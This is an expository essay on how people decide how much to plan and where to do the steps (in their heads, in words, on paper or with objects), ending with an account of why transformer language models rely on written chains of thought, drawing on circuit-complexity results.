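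Studies disagree on whether people plan less in harder tasks. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* (2019) reports that people tended to plan more as a task became more complex, and went back to repetition only when it was also very uncertain. People may still be taking the effort of planning into account. A complex task makes planning harder, but it can also make cached responses worse, because experience is spread over more situations. Whether people should plan more or less then depends on which effect grows faster. Kool and colleagues' experiments are easier to interpret because the long and short turns led to the same planets.

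### Habit or misunderstanding?

All of these results depend on being able to recognize a cached response. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare describe how they came to doubt this after running a two-step experiment whose results neither planning nor repetition could explain. They concluded that their participants had misunderstood the game, and replaced the abstract symbols and percentages with a story that gave a reason for the unusual transitions. Players flew on magic carpets in one version and traveled by spaceship in another. In a 2018 poster, they give the numbers of participants as 21 and 24.

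With the story, the signs of repetition disappeared, and on average people behaved much more like pure planners. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) used simulations to show that a player who plans with a mistaken idea of the game can produce the same mixed pattern as someone who partly plans and partly repeats, which could have misled earlier researchers. For example, a player who believes that symbol A brings luck on both screens will choose A again after winning on the unusual screen. The table above counts this as repetition, but the player was planning from a false belief.

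A pure repeater can also be mistaken for a planner. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) shows that after small changes to the game's design, one can produce the pattern usually taken as a sign of planning.

The challenge seriously weakens the claim that people's ordinary choices are a fixed blend of planning and habit, such as 39 to 61. It weakens the evidence on costs less, because that evidence comes from changes within the same person. A player who misunderstands the game presumably does so on both high-stakes and low-stakes turns, so the misunderstanding can't easily explain why the same player plans more when the stakes go up. Kool and colleagues' games also leave less to misunderstand, because each spaceship always goes to the same planet, and in the later experiments players had to show that they knew the routes.

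The load experiment is more open to another explanation. Remembering two numbers might make a player lose track of which screen was the usual one, and so plan badly instead of falling back on habit. The experiment still shows that good planning in this task needs working memory, at least for people new to it.

Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, recorded people's mouse movements and found signs that they knew a game's structure even when their choices did not use it. Confusion about how a game works therefore can't account for every failure to plan.

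### Watching people plan

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making the steps of planning visible. In experiments that Frederick Callaway and colleagues published in 2022, people steered a cartoon spider through a web, gaining or losing points on each of three moves. Each amount was hidden and equally likely to be −10, −5, +5 or +10. A player could click a location to reveal its amount, but then had to wait three seconds before clicking again.

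Suppose a player has found a route worth 5 points, and the only alternative depends on one hidden amount. Clicking to reveal that amount helps only if it is 10, which happens a quarter of the time. The player then gains 5 points, so the click is worth 1.25 points on average. If the known route is worth 10 points, the click is worth nothing. A player who responds to the value of computation should therefore stop clicking once one route is far enough ahead of the others.

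The 95 people in the first experiment roughly did this. They were more likely to stop the further the best route was ahead of the next best, though they were less sensitive to this gap than the ideal player. On average, they earned 0.92 points less per round than the best possible strategy with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. They followed a route that was currently the most promising on 81.5 percent of clicks.

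In later experiments, Callaway and colleagues varied where the large gains and losses appeared. When these came at the first step, people tended to check that step of each route. When they came at the end, people followed a route to its end before checking another, and if the rules let them click anywhere, they usually started with the final locations. People thus adapted how they planned as well as how much. But they preferred to plan forward in time, even when they had no need to. When large amounts could be anywhere, they revealed a location after the one leading to it 92.4 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent for the ideal strategy.

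These experiments are a stricter test of where people look than of how much they look. The delay had no set value in points, so Callaway and colleagues had to use each player's clicks to estimate how many points the player would give up to avoid the delay on each click. All revealed amounts also stayed on the screen, so players didn't have to remember them.

People can also save effort in ways that lose them money. In 2012, Quentin Huys and colleagues studied people planning routes through a small network in which each move gained or lost a fixed amount. Some moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. People tended to stop considering a route as soon as they came to one of these large losses, a habit researchers call pruning.

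Pruning saves a lot of work, and it did little harm in the group with the 140-pence loss, because few routes led to gains big enough to make up for it. With the 70-pence loss it was a mistake, because people also pruned routes where losing 70 pence led to a gain of 140, which would have left them 70 pence ahead. Huys and colleagues' analysis separated this pruning from a simple dislike of losing money. People seem to have followed a rule that usually saves effort, without checking whether it suited the task. This is what one would expect if working out where to think itself takes too much effort to do afresh each time.

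All these people were playing unfamiliar games for small sums. Online chess can show whether the findings hold when people do something they chose and know well. Thinking about one move also leaves less time for the others, because each player has a limited amount of time for the whole game. Evan Russek and colleagues used a chess program to estimate how much a player would gain in each position by searching further ahead instead of playing the move that looks best at first sight. Players spent longer on positions where the gain was larger, and stronger players did so more consistently.

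The chess evidence is correlational, so people may spend longer on positions where search helps because those positions are also confusing and they get stuck. But confusion alone doesn't obviously explain why this link is stronger in better players. A more natural explanation is that better players have learned to recognize when a position needs thought.

### What practice changes

Practice reduces the effort needed to make a good decision more than any reward an experimenter can offer, partly by making planning unnecessary. In 1988 the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed that each time people work something out, they store a memory of the problem and its answer. When the problem comes up again, they start working it out and recalling the stored answers at the same time, and they use whichever answer comes first. With more practice they have more memories of the problem, so it is more likely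 that one of them comes back quickly.

Suppose the slow method always takes three seconds, and each memory takes between zero and ten seconds to come to mind, with all times equally likely. A single memory comes to mind before the slow method finishes 30 percent of the time. With nine memories, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96 percent. The person then rarely has to wait for the slow method, even though it still takes three seconds.

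Logan and Stuart Klapp tested the idea with sums such as "A + 3 = D". Beginners count through the alphabet, so adding 5 takes longer than adding 2. After many sessions the size of the number made almost no difference, as expected if people were remembering the answers. When Logan and Klapp switched to letters that participants hadn't practiced, they went back to counting. People had learned particular answers and had not become much faster at counting.

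Plans can be stored in the same way. In 2015, Huys and colleagues used their network of gains and losses again and found that people divided long routes into shorter stretches and came to favor particular sequences of moves for each, which differed from person to person. They were still planning, but with larger pieces, much as the driver might plan her errands around "the usual way to the vet" without thinking about each turn.

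Practice can also keep distraction from impairing planning. Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (*Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, 2015) repeated the load experiment with people who had already trained on the two-step task. In two separate studies, the second task no longer impaired their planning.

Economides and colleagues conclude that familiarity lets people plan while doing something else. Logan's theory suggests that players could instead have learned the right response to each kind of turn as a rule. The two-step task has only four kinds, as the table above shows. A rule such as "If I win on the unusual screen, switch" requires no looking ahead but produces the same choices as planning. If trained players were using such rules, practice had turned their plans into cached responses that the task can't distinguish from planning. An experimenter could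 test this by changing which symbol leads where and telling the players, since a planner would adjust immediately and the old rule would fail.

If practice only stored answers, experts should plan less than beginners. Researchers have long used chess to test this prediction. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud, and found that grandmasters chose better moves than weaker players without looking much further ahead. Many psychologists concluded that expertise lies mainly in recognizing good moves.

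In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues published strong evidence that experts plan further ahead. They used a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four rows by nine columns. The game is simple enough to model precisely but has too many possible games to memorize. Their model scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row, explores the most promising moves first and drops the poor ones. They fitted it to each person's moves to estimate how far ahead that person was looking. The estimate rose with expertise, in the laboratory and in a large collection of games that people had played on their phones. Planning depth was inferred from the model, but the model also predicted how long people took and where they looked on the board. Better players also remembered positions more accurately, which may have helped them search further.

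The value of computation explains why the two effects of practice are compatible. Suppose that looking one move ahead improves a choice by 2.5 points on average, a second move adds 1.2, a third 0.6 and a fourth 0.3. Suppose also that each second of time is worth 0.3 points. A beginner takes five seconds per move of lookahead, so a move must add more than 1.5 points to be worthwhile, and only the first does. An expert takes 1.5 seconds per move, which lowers the threshold to 0.45 points, and should look three moves ahead. The expert then plans three times as deep as the beginner and still finishes half a second sooner. In a position the expert knows by heart, the first move of lookahead might add only 0.2 points, which is below the threshold, so the expert shouldn't plan at all.

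Practice therefore replaces planning when situations repeat, but when situations vary, it lets people plan more with the same effort. For example, a taxi driver who gets a new destination with every passenger may plan further ahead as the streets become familiar.

### How much people plan, and in what medium

The experiments show fairly consistently that people plan less when planning takes more steps and more when it earns them more, though they also rely on shortcuts that sometimes fail them. The experiments don't show whether people plan in words. Players of the two-step task have two seconds to choose, enough time to say perhaps five or six words, and they press the same key whether they thought in a sentence, a picture or neither. The brain scans don't show it either, because activity for an upcoming face could come from picturing the face, naming it or just expecting it.

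Load experiments come closer, but the usual load doesn't selectively disrupt one form of planning. Players who have to remember two numbers might repeat them silently, which would interfere with inner speech, or picture them side by side, which would interfere with imagery. Either would also take up working memory that every form of planning needs.

The other studies displayed part of the problem from the start. Callaway and colleagues' players revealed the consequences of each move on a screen, and the chess and four-in-a-row players had a board in front of them. These displays make planning easier to measure, but the studies can't show how much people would have planned without a display, or whether they would have made one themselves. To test whether people need words to plan, an experimenter has to stop them from talking to themselves and compare their planning with how they plan during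 an equally demanding task that doesn't interfere with inner speech.

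## How much of human planning runs through words, paper and objects?

Psychologists can interfere with inner speech by having people repeat a syllable or recite the days of the week aloud while they work on a problem. This technique, called articulatory suppression, keeps the speech system busy, so people find it hard to say anything else to themselves. Researchers compare its effect with that of a nonverbal task, such as tapping a foot, to account for the difficulty of doing two things at once.

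### Blocking inner speech

The Tower of London puzzle is a common test of planning. Players move colored balls between three pegs, one at a time, to match a picture in as few moves as they can. They have to look ahead because the obvious move, putting a ball where it belongs, can block another ball that has to go underneath it.

Jane Lidstone, Elizabeth Meins and Charles Fernyhough gave the puzzle to children in 2010. The review *Inner Speech* reports that the children solved a smaller percentage of problems under articulatory suppression, which blocks speech, and that the impairment was specific to blocked speech. Children who talked to themselves more when they were free to do so showed a larger drop in performance when they couldn't. This was evident only when the children were told to plan ahead, which suggests that they were using speech to plan and not just to stay focused on the puzzle.

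Adults may not need words for the same puzzle. When Louise Phillips and colleagues tested adults on a five-disc version in 1999, articulatory suppression reduced the number of unnecessary moves. Second tasks that occupied spatial memory or general attention tended to increase that number slightly. One interpretation is that the adults had been rehearsing the moves in words, which was a poor way to keep track of positions.

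Inner speech has a clearer role in remembering what to do next. In a task-switching experiment, people might add on some turns and subtract on others. Suppose someone takes 600 milliseconds to respond when every turn is an addition. When the experimenter mixes the tasks, the same person takes 700 milliseconds on turns that repeat the previous task and 850 on turns that change it. The first extra 100 milliseconds is the mixing cost, which comes from keeping track of two tasks. The further 150 is the switching cost. According to *Developmental changes in using verbal self-cueing in task-switching situations*, most studies have found that articulatory suppression increases mixing costs but not switching costs. Tapping did not increase mixing costs.

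Michael Emerson and Akira Miyake found in 2003 that suppression did more harm when the display gave people little or no reminder of which task came next. So people seem to use words as reminders. The driver with three errands, for example, might say "vet first" to stop herself from heading for the parcel depot. The words help her follow her plan, but she may have made the plan without them.

All these conclusions depend on the control task. Tapping a foot may interfere less than reciting words just because it is easier, not because it leaves language free. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* gives an example from research on false beliefs, in which people have to predict what someone who is mistaken about the facts will do. In one experiment, a verbal task impaired this ability and a nonverbal one did not. When other researchers matched the two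 tasks better for difficulty, both impaired it. The same doubt applies to the children's puzzle, although difficulty alone does not easily explain the link with how much each child talked.

Researchers also differ in what they ask participants to say, how, and at what rhythm. A 2026 review, *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, argues that these choices change which processes the task disrupts, so effect sizes from different laboratories may not be comparable. The broadest survey of the method, *Verbal interference paradigms*, covers 101 studies that included a control. It finds more support for the idea that people use inner speech to remind themselves, or to hold the parts of a calculation, than for the idea that they use it to reason about detailed visual material.

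### Planning without language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. If people needed language to plan, severe aphasia would leave them unable to plan. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men whose aphasia had left them unable to use grammar. When a sentence would still make sense with its subject and object swapped, the men could not reliably tell who had done what to whom. But they could do subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, and calculations with brackets.

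Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review many such cases in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Some people with severe damage to both vocabulary and grammar still do well on tests of planning, logic, causal reasoning and finding their way. Other people with brain damage have trouble solving problems even though their language appears intact.

People with aphasia show what is possible without language, but people with intact language might still use it to plan. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore also rely on brain scans of healthy people. Researchers first locate each person's language network, the areas that respond more to language than to a similar task without it, and then check whether those areas respond during other tasks. They are largely inactive during arithmetic, formal logic, reading computer code and tasks that tax working memory. When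 these tasks are difficult, they activate a different set of areas, known as the multiple demand network.

The scans seem to conflict with the experiments on blocked speech, which may be partly because the two methods measure different things. The language network deals with the meanings of words and how they combine, while a separate area plans the movements of speech. Someone who silently repeats "add, subtract, add" may be relying mainly on the sounds of the words. Articulatory suppression would disrupt this repetition even if the person did the arithmetic itself without language.

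Language can also be useful without being necessary. A person can do the weekly shopping without a list and still take one every time. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on whether language makes thinking easier is complex and controversial. Their case is strongest against the claim that thought requires language, and they say that no form of thinking tested so far requires it.

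Another objection is that people with aphasia had decades of language before they lost it, and may have used it to learn how to plan. Deaf children who grow up for years with almost no language they can perceive provide a partial test. They can still learn mathematics and work through chains of cause and effect, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. That delay could come from missing information rather than from lacking words to think in. People learn much of what they know about the world from what others tell them, and it's hard to plan a trip without knowing where things are.

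Watumull disputes this conclusion in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. He bases his argument on aesthetic philosophy and a theory of grammar. Overturning the findings on aphasia would require a different kind of evidence, such as a planning task that people with severe aphasia consistently fail only because they have lost language.

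### How often people think in words

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has people carry a beeper that goes off at random and note what was in their mind just before the beep. In a study of 30 students that he published with Christopher Heavey in 2008, students reported inner speech in about a quarter of the samples and mental images in somewhat more. Some students reported no inner speech, while others reported it most of the time. In about a fifth of the samples, students reported a definite thought without any words or images, which Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking.

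These samples came from all sorts of moments, and few may have involved planning, so we can't use them to estimate what share of planning people do in words. A thought that seems wordless may also still involve language. *How Abstract (Non-embodied) Linguistic Representations Augment Cognitive Control* suggests there may be a gradient from full silent sentences to language so compressed that the person no longer experiences it as speech.

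A 2024 study by Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared 46 people who report very little inner speech with 47 who report a lot. The first group remembered lists of words less well and found it harder to judge whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. But they were no worse at switching between tasks, which inner speech is supposed to help with. Nedergaard has said that some of them tapped a different finger for each task. They apparently used an external movement in place of a silent word. None of the tests measured planning, so the study can't show whether people with little inner speech also plan by other means.

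### Calculating with imaginary beads

Mental abacus is a clear example of slow, step-by-step thinking that relies on images. Children in several Asian countries learn to calculate on a Japanese-style abacus, in which each column has one bead worth five and four beads worth one each. With enough practice, they can calculate without the abacus by imagining the beads moving.

To add 25 to 37, for example, a child pictures three tens in one column and seven units in the next, made from a five bead and two ones. Adding two tens brings the tens column to five. The units column has no second five bead, so the child adds the remaining five by removing the five bead and adding a ten. This leaves six tens and two units, or 62. Each step starts from the position that the previous one produced.

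In a study published in 2012, Michael Frank and David Barner tested people in India who were practiced at calculating on an imagined abacus. They seemed to store the abacus as a set of columns and could manage only three or four at a time, about the number of objects that people can usually hold in visual memory. A simultaneous verbal task disrupted them relatively little. It disrupted untrained people more, presumably because they were talking themselves through the sums.

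The method shows that someone can carry out a long series of dependent steps without saying them internally, even in a subject most people learn in words. However, it takes years to learn, and arithmetic isn't planning.

### Turning a shape to see how it fits

People can also avoid imagining a step by doing it. In the video game Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall down the screen, and the player turns and slides them to fill rows. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded players' keystrokes and found that they turned the shapes more often than they needed to place them.

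A shape with four possible orientations should need zero, one, two or three turns equally often, for an average of 1.5. Players exceeded this average, and they sometimes began turning a shape before they could have decided where to put it. Turning too far slowed the player down, because the key turned shapes in only one direction and getting back took up to three more turns. At an average of 250 milliseconds between keystrokes, that could take three-quarters of a second in a fast game.

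Kirsh and Maglio explain the extra turns as a way of getting information. They call an action epistemic if its main purpose is to make thinking easier, and pragmatic if it brings the person physically closer to a goal. A player can give a shape a quarter turn on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, while imagining the same turn takes an estimated 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. Turning the shape on the screen is therefore quicker, and the player doesn't have to keep an image of it in mind while comparing it with the gaps below.

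The second figure comes from a pilot test in which three players saw two shapes side by side and pressed a button to say whether they matched. It seems to include the time they took to look at the shapes and respond, so imagining the turn probably took less time. Even so, the gap is large enough that turning the shape on the screen would often save time.

Players turned some shapes that were only partly visible. At medium speed, a shape could take about half a second to appear fully, and turning it could reveal the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players did this more often when the visible part and its column weren't enough to identify the shape. When the column was enough to tell them which shape it was, they turned it no more often than a shape they could recognize from the visible part alone. Yet in interviews, no player reported noticing that different shapes started in different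 columns. They had learned when the information was useful without knowing they had learned it, so people can choose a good place to do a step without consciously weighing the options.

Later research conflicts on whether players turn and move shapes for information more often as they improve. Some kinds of backtracking increased among players who practiced over time, but a study with a wider range of skill found that more expert players turned and moved shapes for information less often. A decline would make sense if experts recognize more shapes and gaps at a glance and so have less to find out.

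Turning a shape on the screen is a fast, nonverbal form of external thinking. It replaces the slower step of turning the shape mentally, so time pressure can lead people to externalize their thinking as well as to skip it.

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers used the Tetris research to argue for the extended mind. On this view, a notebook or screen can be part of a person's mind if it plays the same role that a process in the head would. Using a notebook saves a person the same time and effort whether or not this view is right.

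### What paper and objects do

Paper helps most when a person has to keep a result while working on something else. In 1978, Graham Hitch found that people doing sums made more errors the longer they had to remember a partial result before writing it down. Someone who writes each digit as soon as they know it can safely forget it.

Objects can also enforce rules that people would otherwise have to remember. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In 1994, Jiajie Zhang and Donald Norman made versions with the same structure but different objects. One version used cups full of coffee, which would spill if a player stacked them in a forbidden order. People made fewer errors when the objects ruled out illegal moves, because they had fewer rules to keep in mind while looking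 for a solution.

A display can also make up for limited planning. In 1999 Kenneth Gilhooly and colleagues asked younger and older adults (average ages 21 and 67) to plan Tower of London solutions aloud before moving anything. The younger adults planned about 6.0 moves ahead, while the older adults planned about 4.2 and made more mistakes in their plans. Yet both groups needed a similar number of moves to solve most of the puzzles, probably because the older adults could see the discs and work out the rest as they went. Move counts alone would have made the two groups seem to plan about equally well.

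### Making each move more costly

If people use the objects around them to help them think because it takes little effort, they should do more in their heads when acting takes more effort. Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne tested this in 1998 with the 8-puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles in a frame with room for nine. Players slide one tile at a time into the empty space until the tiles are in the right arrangement. Beginners often put a tile in its final place whenever they can, then have to move it again to get the others past.

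In an experiment by O'Hara and Payne, one group moved tiles in a puzzle by pressing a single key, while the other had to type a string of characters for every move. The people who had to type solved the puzzles in fewer moves and waited longer between them. When O'Hara and Payne recorded people thinking aloud, those who had to type also said more about their plans. People who had started with typing kept their advantage after switching to the easier controls, so they had learned something about solving the puzzle and were not just being careful with the keyboard. In another experiment, people also found shorter solutions to the Tower of Hanoi when moves were harder to make.

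Suppose a player can see where a move leads either by trying it or by picturing it for two seconds. If a move takes half a second, trying it and undoing it takes one second, so the player should try it. If a move takes three seconds to type, trying it and undoing it takes six, so the player should picture it instead, even though picturing it is no easier than before.

*Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind* (Waldron, Patrick and colleagues, 2006) repeated the result with 72 students, who rearranged ten colored blocks in a grid of 16 spaces to match a target pattern. Half moved a block with an arrow key, and the other half typed an instruction such as "move_left", which added about 2.5 seconds to each move. Typing reduced the average number of moves per puzzle from 44.6 to 35.8, a drop of about two standard deviations, which is a very large effect for a psychology experiment. Students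 who typed also took about two-thirds longer between moves and were less likely to say they had finished when the patterns didn't match.

The students who typed also looked at the target more often, 28.9 times per puzzle compared with 19.1. They did more of the searching in their heads but relied more on information from the display, which still showed both patterns. "Planning in the head" therefore only partly describes what they did.

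A delay after each move could make people plan more just because they can't act while they wait, so they give up almost nothing by thinking. O'Hara and Payne studied this kind of delay in *Planning and the user interface* (1999), but they also ran an experiment in which undoing a move took more effort while moving forward was as quick as ever. People had no enforced pause to think in, but they still planned more, as we would expect if they wanted to avoid mistakes that were hard to correct.

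None of these experiments distinguishes planning in words from planning in pictures. They do show that the effort of acting on the world can lead people to do more steps in their heads.

### When looking takes longer

Waldron and colleagues also varied how hard it was to see the target. One group could always see it, a second had to uncover it by moving the mouse over it, and a third had to do that and then wait 2.5 seconds.

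| | Always visible | Move the mouse | Move the mouse and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the target per puzzle | 49.4 | 21.2 | 5.3 |
| Moves made per look | 0.9 | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| Total moves per puzzle | 38.0 | 40.2 | 42.4 |
| Wrongly stopping, per puzzle | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The harder the target was to see, the more students relied on memory. This time their solutions got longer and less accurate, probably because they had to remember the colors and positions of ten blocks while working out how to move them. So making information harder to see can improve or impair planning, depending on what people then have to do in their heads. In later experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, people facing the same 2.5-second wait used fewer moves and were better at resuming after an interruption. The puzzle's final arrangement is much easier to remember than that of ten blocks, which may have left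 people enough working memory to plan.

Even small delays affect whether people rely on memory or look again. In 2000, Wai-Tat Fu and Wayne Gray had people copy a pattern of blocks. When the pattern took an extra second to appear, people looked at it less often, studied it for longer and copied more blocks after each look. They also made more errors.

Gray and colleagues used the copying task again in 2006 to compare two theories. In the first, people treat the outside world as their memory and use their own as little as possible. In the second, people have no such preference and choose whatever combination of looking and remembering takes the least time. The results fitted the second theory better. People relied more on memory as the delay grew, even when it grew by only a fraction of a second.

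### Each step goes where it costs least

Together, the experiments on moving, looking and turning support a simple rule. People tend to do each step of a problem in whichever medium has the lowest total cost:

cost of a step = time + effort + (chance of an error × cost of that error).

Suppose the driver needs five seconds to write down when the vet closes, has a 2 percent chance of forgetting if she doesn't, and would waste ten minutes if she forgot. The expected loss from not writing it down is 0.02 × 600 = 12 seconds, so she should write it down. If the vet is around the corner and a wasted trip takes only two minutes, the expected loss is 2.4 seconds and she shouldn't bother. Within one plan, the same person may do one step on the envelope, another in words and a third by picturing the street.

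Mental effort is hard to measure, so the experiments keep the mental work the same and vary how long an action takes. If people then shift work between their heads and the world around them in the predicted direction, the researcher doesn't need to know exactly how unpleasant they find the mental work.

The rule gives words no special status. Silent speech is quick, always available and good at holding a short sequence such as "vet, parcel, frozen food", but less suitable for the layout of a junction. This would explain why blocking speech affects people's memory for what comes next more clearly than their ability to solve a spatial puzzle.

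### Using more help than necessary

People don't always follow the rule. In their 2016 review of cognitive offloading, Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert argue that the decision to offload depends on how good people think their memory is, as well as on how good it is. Someone who underestimates their memory will write down things they would have remembered. In an experiment Risko and Timothy Dunn published in 2015, people often chose to write down lists of only two items, although they could remember such lists almost perfectly.

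Gilbert and colleagues measured the bias more precisely in 2020. People had to remember to do something special with certain items on a screen. They could rely on memory and earn 10 points for each item they remembered, or set reminders and earn fewer points for each. A person who remembers 60 percent of the items unaided earns an average of 6 points an item. If they would remember almost every item with reminders, they should set them only when each remembered item earns more than about 6 points. People tended to set reminders even when they would have earned more on average by relying on memory.

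Low confidence partly explained the bias toward reminders. People also seem to be avoiding effort, because Chhavi Sachdeva and Gilbert found that the bias shrank when pay depended on performance. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people care only about time. The copying task may differ because people repeat the same quick choice many times and can learn which method is faster. Someone deciding whether to set a reminder has to predict how well they will remember, and can easily be wrong.

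AI assistants go further because they can do the reasoning as well as store its results. In three experiments reported in 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave had 1,372 participants answer puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Some could consult an AI assistant, and the experimenters secretly controlled whether it gave the right answer. In the first experiment, people with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they were doing did not eliminate the pattern.

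Asking the assistant takes a few seconds, but checking its answer can take as much thought as solving the puzzle. People who want to save effort therefore have a reason not to check, especially if the assistant is usually right. The puzzles were short and needed no long sequence of actions, so the effect may be larger or smaller for planning. But someone who accepts a finished route from an assistant skips the intermediate steps that a driver crossing out routes on an envelope still has to work through.

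## Why do language models plan in written steps?

Most current language models use a design called the transformer, in which a conclusion reached in a late layer can get back to the first layer only as written text. They therefore depend more on writing than a person planning on paper, who could usually do some of the same steps in her head.

### How information moves through a transformer

A transformer gives each token its own column of layers. At each layer, a column collects information from the columns of earlier tokens through attention, then transforms the result. At layer 31, for example, it can collect only what the earlier columns had computed by layer 30. Information therefore moves up the layers and forward through the text, but never down. Each token the model writes starts a new column at the bottom layer.

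Suppose a model with 40 layers is planning the driver's three errands and works out at layer 30 that the vet closes first. Later columns can look this up only from layer 31 onward, which leaves ten layers for any conclusion that depends on it. If the model writes "vet first", every later column has the result from the first layer and can use all 40 layers to build on it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero.

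Any long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text at some point. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the chain of thought to working memory because it holds intermediate results that the model needs for further steps. Unlike a person's working memory, it can hold thousands of words. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while each layer passes on thousands of numbers, so the model has to reduce what it has worked out to a few words.

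The words the model writes have to contain its intermediate results. Li, Liu and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Jason Wei and colleagues, in which a model wrote a row of dots about as long as its written steps would have been. It did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots gave the model extra forward passes but didn't return any results to the first layer.

### Five cups and 64 swaps

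Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. A list gives 64 swaps, beginning with "swap the first and second" and "swap the second and third". The task is to say where each cup ends up.

A model that writes its steps can do one swap at a time. It starts from A B C D E, writes B A C D E after the first swap and B C A D E after the second, and continues until it has written an order for each of the 64 swaps. Each step needs only the previous order and the next swap, so a list of 1,000 swaps takes more steps but doesn't make any single step harder.

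A model that answers immediately has to finish within its layers. At one swap per layer, it would need 64 layers. Merging neighboring swaps is faster. The first two swaps together move the cup in first place to third, the cup in second to first, and the cup in third to second. This combined effect is the same whichever cups are in those places, so the model can merge swaps 63 and 64 without knowing what the first 62 did. It can merge all 32 pairs at the same time, then merge the 32 results into 16, and so on down to 1, which takes six rounds.

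Doubling the list adds one round, so 128 swaps take seven rounds and 1,000 take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a model's number of layers is fixed, so for any model some lists are too long for this method.

Some trained models do merge in this way. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, then examined their activity layer by layer. The models had worked out roughly exponentially longer sequences with each layer, as expected if they were merging, and showed no sign of doing one rearrangement at a time. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible final orders. The models were almost perfect up to about the length they had trained on, but their accuracy fell steeply beyond it.

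An ordinary model should be able to handle a list of 64 swaps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows by mathematical construction that 32 layers are enough for tasks of this kind with up to 107 items, and 80 layers for up to 440,000. The extra 48 layers multiply the maximum length by about 4,100, or 2¹², so each doubling takes four layers.

A real model may not have learned to use its layers this way. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) a series of rearrangements of five items. Without written reasoning, the model gave the right final order in only 3 of 100 cases with two rearrangements. With written reasoning, it was right in 96 of 100, and in 24 of 25 cases with 64 rearrangements. Two rearrangements need only one merge, so a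 shortage of layers is unlikely to explain the failures without written reasoning. Lee also cautions that the mathematical limits don't establish why a model fails on a short list.

Lee then gave ten models documents in which five people swapped rooms up to 1,000 times. At 1,000 swaps, three models solved all five documents by written reasoning alone. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, typically used 3,092 tokens of reasoning for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. That is about 30 tokens a swap at each length, as we would expect if it was working through the list in order. Lee also had models only list the swaps, which a small program then applied. With this method, all seven models tested both ways at 1,000 swaps solved every document. They could read the swaps without difficulty, so the hard part was keeping track of the rooms.

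### What the theorems prove

Merging needs more rounds for longer lists. With up to four cups, there is a cleverer method that needs the same number of rounds however long the list is. For three cups, for example, it is enough to track whether the number of swaps is odd or even, along with a count that cycles through three values. Nobody has found such a method for five cups, and most theorists believe that none exists.

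This belief comes from the study of circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations called gates. Circuits can solve problems in a class called TC⁰ in a fixed number of rounds for inputs of any length n, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. Another class, NC¹, allows the number of rounds to grow with the logarithm of n, as it does when merging swaps. In 1986 David Barrington proved that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a fixed number of rounds were enough for the cups, it would be enough for everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Theorists doubt that they are the same but have not proved that they differ.

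A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought are consistent with this limit.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much written steps add to what a transformer can compute. The answer depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length, n. The table combines their results with later results on the cups.

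| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Can it follow five cups through a list of any length? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | No, unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same |
| About log n (10 for an input of 1,000 tokens) | Little or nothing more | No, on the same assumption |
| About n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed set of states can do | Yes, because five cups have only 120 possible orders |
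| Any polynomial in n | Exactly what an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Yes |

The results in the last two rows assume an idealized form of attention, which divides all its weight equally among the best-matching tokens. They also assume a slightly more flexible version of the step that rescales numbers between layers. They prove that a transformer with suitable parameters exists, but not that training would produce it.

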